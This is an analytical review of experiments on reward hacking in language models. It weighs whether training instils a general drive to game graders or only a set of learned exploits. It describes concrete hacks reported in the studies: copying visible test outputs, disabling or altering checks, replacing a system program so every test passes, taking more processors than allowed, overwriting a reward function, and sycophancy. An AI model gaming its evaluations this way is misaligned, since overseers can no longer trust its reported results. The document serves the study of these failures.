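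Learning to write poems that game a grader doesn't teach a model how to get past a software test, so transfer from such examples to coding would support the propensity explanation. However, the dataset also includes coding tasks, which could have taught exploits that were useful in the tests. Khalifa and colleagues point out that most of the dataset's demonstrations are deliberately chosen hacks, whereas hacks made up only a very small share of their own fine-tuning data. A model trained on so many hacks may learn both how to hack and that its trainers expect it to.

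### Weak tests in unfamiliar coding problems

In the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, the exploit that the models had practised was of little use on the held-out problems. In training, the models hacked arithmetic puzzles, mostly by disabling the check. They then had to write programs for two standard sets of coding problems, HumanEval and the harder LeetCodeDataset. They saw up to three tests and were told that only passing them would earn a reward, while further tests stayed hidden. A second language model, gpt-5-nano, then judged which passing programs were hacks, such as those that copied the expected answers.

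The table gives the share of programs passing the visible tests that the judge counted as hacks:

| Model | HumanEval, before training | HumanEval, after training | LeetCodeDataset, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | near zero | 17% | 10% |

Qwen3-8B was still at 3% on HumanEval after supervised fine-tuning on example hacks, and reached 17% only after reinforcement learning, in which it earned rewards for hacking in the puzzles. The example hacks alone therefore did not produce most of the rise.

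The design favours the propensity explanation, because the prompt contains the tests and any model that can write simple functions can write a program that returns three expected answers. The judge's labels agreed with human annotators' in 75% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and problem set, so misjudged programs are unlikely to explain a rise from 3% to 38%. It is uncertain whether the models cheated more because they could solve fewer problems honestly. During training, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B shifted from honest solutions to hacks on the puzzles, and if their coding also got worse, they would have been stuck more often on HumanEval.

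Khalifa and colleagues attribute the lower rates on LeetCodeDataset to its harder problems, which they say make hacks harder to carry out. But copying three answers takes about the same effort on a hard problem as on an easy one. Hacking probably also fell by more than the rates did, because the rates leave out programs that fail the visible tests. If 70 of 100 programs passed those tests on HumanEval and 30 of 100 on LeetCodeDataset (invented figures), Qwen2.5-7B's rates would correspond to about 27 hacks on HumanEval and 4 on LeetCodeDataset. The models presumably got stuck more often on the harder problems, yet they cheated less.

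The models' ability to carry out the exploit may still explain some of the difference. In one HumanEval example, both visible tests expected the answer 1, and the model returned 1 every time. Returning a single fixed answer fails when the expected answers differ, as they did in a LeetCode example. Alternatively, the models may have tried to solve the longer, harder problems and so used the exploit less often, even though they could have carried it out. Asking the models to pass the visible tests by any means would distinguish these explanations.

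### Exploits that the model has to find

In 2026, researchers used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B in a varied set of exploitable coding environments, some from existing benchmarks and some new. They told the models nothing about exploits beforehand, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues supplied descriptions. Any change in the models' tendency to reward hack therefore came from the training itself, not from documents or prompts that made hacking seem normal.

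Earlier experiments typically had one to three exploits that worked on every problem. In this study, many exploits required the model to examine the particular task, because the researchers expected hacks that a model can't memorise to generalise better. GPT-OSS partly avoided this requirement by learning, in one environment, to replace a system program so that every test appeared to pass, whatever the problem.

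GPT-OSS and Kimi both found their first exploits fairly easily and went on to hack often in training. GPT-OSS frequently wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, while the researchers never saw Kimi write that it would cheat. Kimi was less willing to hack at the start, was harder to train, and never found an exploit in one of the software environments.

#### An uneven rise

On held-out tests including School of Reward Hacks, the impossible tasks of Zhong and colleagues, and a chess environment, the trained models tried to hack much more often than the original models and succeeded more often. In another held-out test, the model could speed up a calculation by taking more processors than it was allowed, and it hacked this test steadily more often during training. It also found hacks that the researchers had not expected, such as doing long calculations in advance so that they did not count towards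 the measured time.

The gains varied widely between tests. They were largest where the test resembled the coding tasks in training or where it was fairly obvious how the model would earn its score. The researchers expected the trained models to hack one environment every time because it was similar to some of the training, but the models did poorly there. In the transcripts, models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped. Sometimes that exploit worked, and sometimes the model had misunderstood what would earn the reward.

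The researchers conclude that the models learned a wide range of hacking strategies and a weak drive to use them, but not a general drive to seek reward. They argue that a general drive would have produced fairly even gains wherever the reward could be gamed, but add that their training may have been too weak or too narrow to produce one.

#### Why a willing model could still hack unevenly

A general rise in propensity would produce even gains only if the model noticed exploits equally often everywhere. Suppose training raises the use of noticed exploits from 10% to 60% in every environment and changes nothing else. The model notices obvious exploits in 90% of attempts and hidden ones in 5%, and it always succeeds when it tries (all figures invented):

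| | Before training | After training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious exploits | 9% | 54% | 45 points |
| Hidden exploits | 0.5% | 3% | 2.5 points |

The model is six times as likely to use each kind of exploit, but in 100 attempts per environment, a researcher would expect about 45 more hacks in one and two or three more in the other. The smaller increase would be easy to miss. Uneven gains are therefore weak evidence against a general rise in propensity, particularly when the gains are largest where the exploit is easiest to see.

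Results from two of the held-out environments suggest that the models searched little for exploits but were willing to use the ones they found. In a maze task, the model could have looked through the files, found the reward function and noticed that it could be gamed. It seldom looked, but when it did, it gamed the reward successfully. In a number-guessing task, both trained models took the most rewarding action when they came across it, but they rarely explored enough to find it. These results do not show that training made the models more willing to use exploits, because the original models might also have used them after finding them.

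Training may have made the models search less for new exploits without making them less inclined to cheat. The researchers gave slightly lower rewards for longer answers during training, and suggest that this may have discouraged exploration. Exploits that worked on every problem may have had the same effect, since a model that always passes with its usual exploit learns little about looking for others.

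Other results better support the toolkit explanation. In the training environments, the models tried several strategies until one worked, but they often didn't persist like this in unfamiliar tasks. They also hacked much more often in software tasks than elsewhere. A model that had learned to recognise certain openings, such as a readable test file, would behave this way. Still, a toolkit of software exploits can't explain why the models also hacked more on the parts of School of Reward Hacks that don't involve software. The researchers cite this as evidence that the models learned something more general.

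A test by Højmark and colleagues also favours a broader change. A GPT-OSS 120B model that Redwood Research had trained to hack followed a grader's supposed preferences much more closely than the original model did. This may be the same model or a close relative. The test required no search, because documents had already taught the model those preferences.

#### Whether the training was too weak

The researchers give several reasons why more training might have produced broader hacking. They tried few settings and few repeated runs, and Kimi's training never worked as well as GPT-OSS's. GPT-OSS began to produce random text in a small share of attempts near the end of its run, so they discarded that part of the run. The steady rise in the processor environment also suggests that transfer had not levelled off.

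Weak training is a better explanation for Kimi than for GPT-OSS, which hacked reliably in the training environments. But frequent hacking in training doesn't guarantee strong pressure towards a general drive to reward hack. Once nearly every attempt in an environment earns the full reward, further reinforcement learning there exerts little pressure. The researchers changed the mix of environments as some environments reached this point, which would have reduced the problem.

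The researchers also added a prompt midway through training that strongly forbade hacking. The hack rate dropped but soon recovered, and the model never mentioned the prohibition in the transcripts that the researchers read. A new prompt doesn't remove a skill, so the drop must have come from the model choosing to hack less. The recovery was probably also a change in willingness, because the model was returning to exploits it had used before the prompt. However, this happened in the training environments, and hacking on the impossible tasks rose only slightly after about 50 more steps.

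#### Limited and rare transfer in other experiments

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* also reports partial transfer, in models trained in four environments with different flaws, including a reward that the model could tamper with and a score that depended on its own assessment of its answers. The learned exploits transferred "in structured but limited ways". Limited transfer could come from a toolkit of learned exploits or from a general willingness to exploit flaws that appears only where the model notices one. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of three loopholes, their coding model switched to the one that remained, but this doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, because the model had encountered all three in training.

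Denison and colleagues (2024) found that reward hacking transferred, but very rarely. They trained a version of Claude 2 on a series of environments with increasingly serious exploits, starting with flattery, and then gave it the chance to overwrite its own reward function. The trained model did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts (0.14%), and the original model did so in none of 100,000. The original model's true rate is therefore very probably below 0.003%, which would mean that training increased the rate at least 45-fold.

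*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such experiments, attributes the low rate to the rarity of spontaneous generalisation, not to a lack of capability. This is right for the trained model, which must have had the capability to succeed 45 times. But the original model may or may not have been able to overwrite the function, so the review's explanation doesn't show whether the tendency to reward hack or the ability to find exploits grew.

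### Transfer between unrelated kinds of hacking

A transfer test gives clearer evidence about the tendency to reward hack if the training teaches nothing about the exploits in the test. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind. The researchers trained a model to get high scores from a learned rating of its answers. A second network, the auditor, checked for answers that exploited flaws in the rating, and the model received a lower reward when the auditor detected one.

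They ran this training separately for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), overlong answers and coding tasks. They measured sycophancy by whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. In the coding tasks, the model could solve the problem properly or game the task by copying the expected outputs from visible tests or altering the checks. Training on sycophancy alone raised the rate of code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Training on coding alone raised sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the model received no reward for agreeing with users.

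Training a model to agree with users shouldn't teach it how to copy outputs from a test or change a check. If the model could already find and use these exploits, the most natural explanation for the rise in code gaming is that it became more willing to give a grader whatever earns a high score. The result for transfer from code gaming to sycophancy is arguably cleaner. The user's disagreement is in the prompt and any model can give in to it, so sycophancy shouldn't be limited by the ability to find an exploit or carry it out.

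#### How the inference could fail

Only a small part of the rise could have come from sycophancy training damaging the model's coding and so leaving it stuck more often. Before any of this training, the three models in the study solved between 28.5% and 33.2% of the coding problems, so even a model that lost its coding ability entirely would have been stuck at most 1.5 times as often. If it cheated at the same rate when stuck, code gaming would have risen from 4.2% to about 6%, but it rose to 28.3%.

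A more serious objection is that the model may have learned a general skill of working out what a grader will accept. A sycophantic model practices this by guessing which answer will please, and the same habit could lead it to notice that visible tests decide its score. GPT-3.5 Turbo's reasoning changed in this direction when it learned to hack simple questions. The auditor may have strengthened the effect, because the model got more reward by finding flaws that the auditor missed. Researchers could check this by asking both the original and the sycophantic model to pass the coding tests by any means.

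The training may also have weakened the model's safeguards in general, as fine-tuning on honest answers apparently did for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model would then be more willing to cheat, but not because of its experience of hacking. The 4.2% comes from a model that had not gone through this reinforcement learning. A better control would go through the same training on the same conversations, but with a rating that does not reward sycophancy.

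Learned sycophancy also doesn't always spread to code. The GPT-3.5 Turbo study fine-tuned one copy of the model on 500 answers that agreed with the user and another on 500 unselected answers to the same questions. The sycophantic copy hacked more on most of the other question sets, but not when choosing between programs or handling emails. Choosing between programs took no skill, so a general rise in willingness to cheat should have shown up there. The training was much lighter than in Beigi and colleagues' study, which may explain the difference.

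The reverse result also has a weakness, because reinforcement learning on code might make a model less sure of its facts, which would lead it to give in to users more often. Testing whether the model still gives the correct answer when no user disagrees would show how much it has forgotten.

The auditor's results do not show whether the two kinds of hacking share a cause. An auditor trained on either sycophancy or overlong answers detected the other almost as well, but detection transferred poorly to and from coding, scoring 0.55 to 0.62, where guessing scores 0.5. The auditor reads the activations of the model that does the rating, so this poor transfer shows that the rater represents coding exploits differently from the other two. The hacking model may still have produced them all for the same reason.

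### The designs compared

The fifth column of the table gives the researchers' own conclusions, and the last gives what can be inferred from each design.

| Experiment | Does the held-out prompt reveal the exploit? | Skill needed | Control for ability | Researchers' conclusion | Inferred from the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, simple questions | Often | Almost none | Honest fine-tuning, in the supervised version only | Hacking generalises to new tasks | Mostly propensity, with some effect of fine-tuning itself |
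| GPT-4.1, minor to serious harm | Yes, through the scoring rules | Working out the right commands | Unhackable tasks | Minor hacks can lead to serious ones | Propensity or skill at reading the rules |
| School of Reward Hacks | Varies | Varies | Models fine-tuned on honest answers to the same requests | Hacking generalises to new tasks | Unclear, since the examples also teach methods |
| Khalifa and colleagues, arithmetic to coding | Shows the weak tests | Little | Counts only programs that pass the visible tests | A disposition generalises | Mostly propensity |
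| Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B | Varies | From little to a lot | Original models only | A toolkit and a light drive to use it | Some rise in propensity, with weak search |
| Beigi and colleagues, sycophancy to coding | Shows the tests | Little | Original model only | Hacking transfers between domains | Propensity, unless the model learned to read graders |

The two results in the table that disagree most, one suggesting a disposition and the other a toolkit, could both come from the same change in a model. In Khalifa and colleagues' coding problems, the prompt contains the weak tests, so a model willing to exploit them doesn't have to search for them. In the maze, the model has to open the right file first. Training that made models more willing to use exploits, but no more thorough in looking for them, would therefore raise hacking a great deal on the coding problems and hardly at all in the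 maze.

The models and the training also differed, so this explanation is unproven. Researchers could test it by telling both the original and the trained GPT-OSS which file contains the maze's reward function. If the trained model then hacks far more often than the original, the toolkit explanation would lose much of its support, because the trained model would have been willing to hack but unable to find the file. If both hack equally often, training did not make the model more willing to cheat in the maze, and the gains elsewhere would look more like practised tricks.
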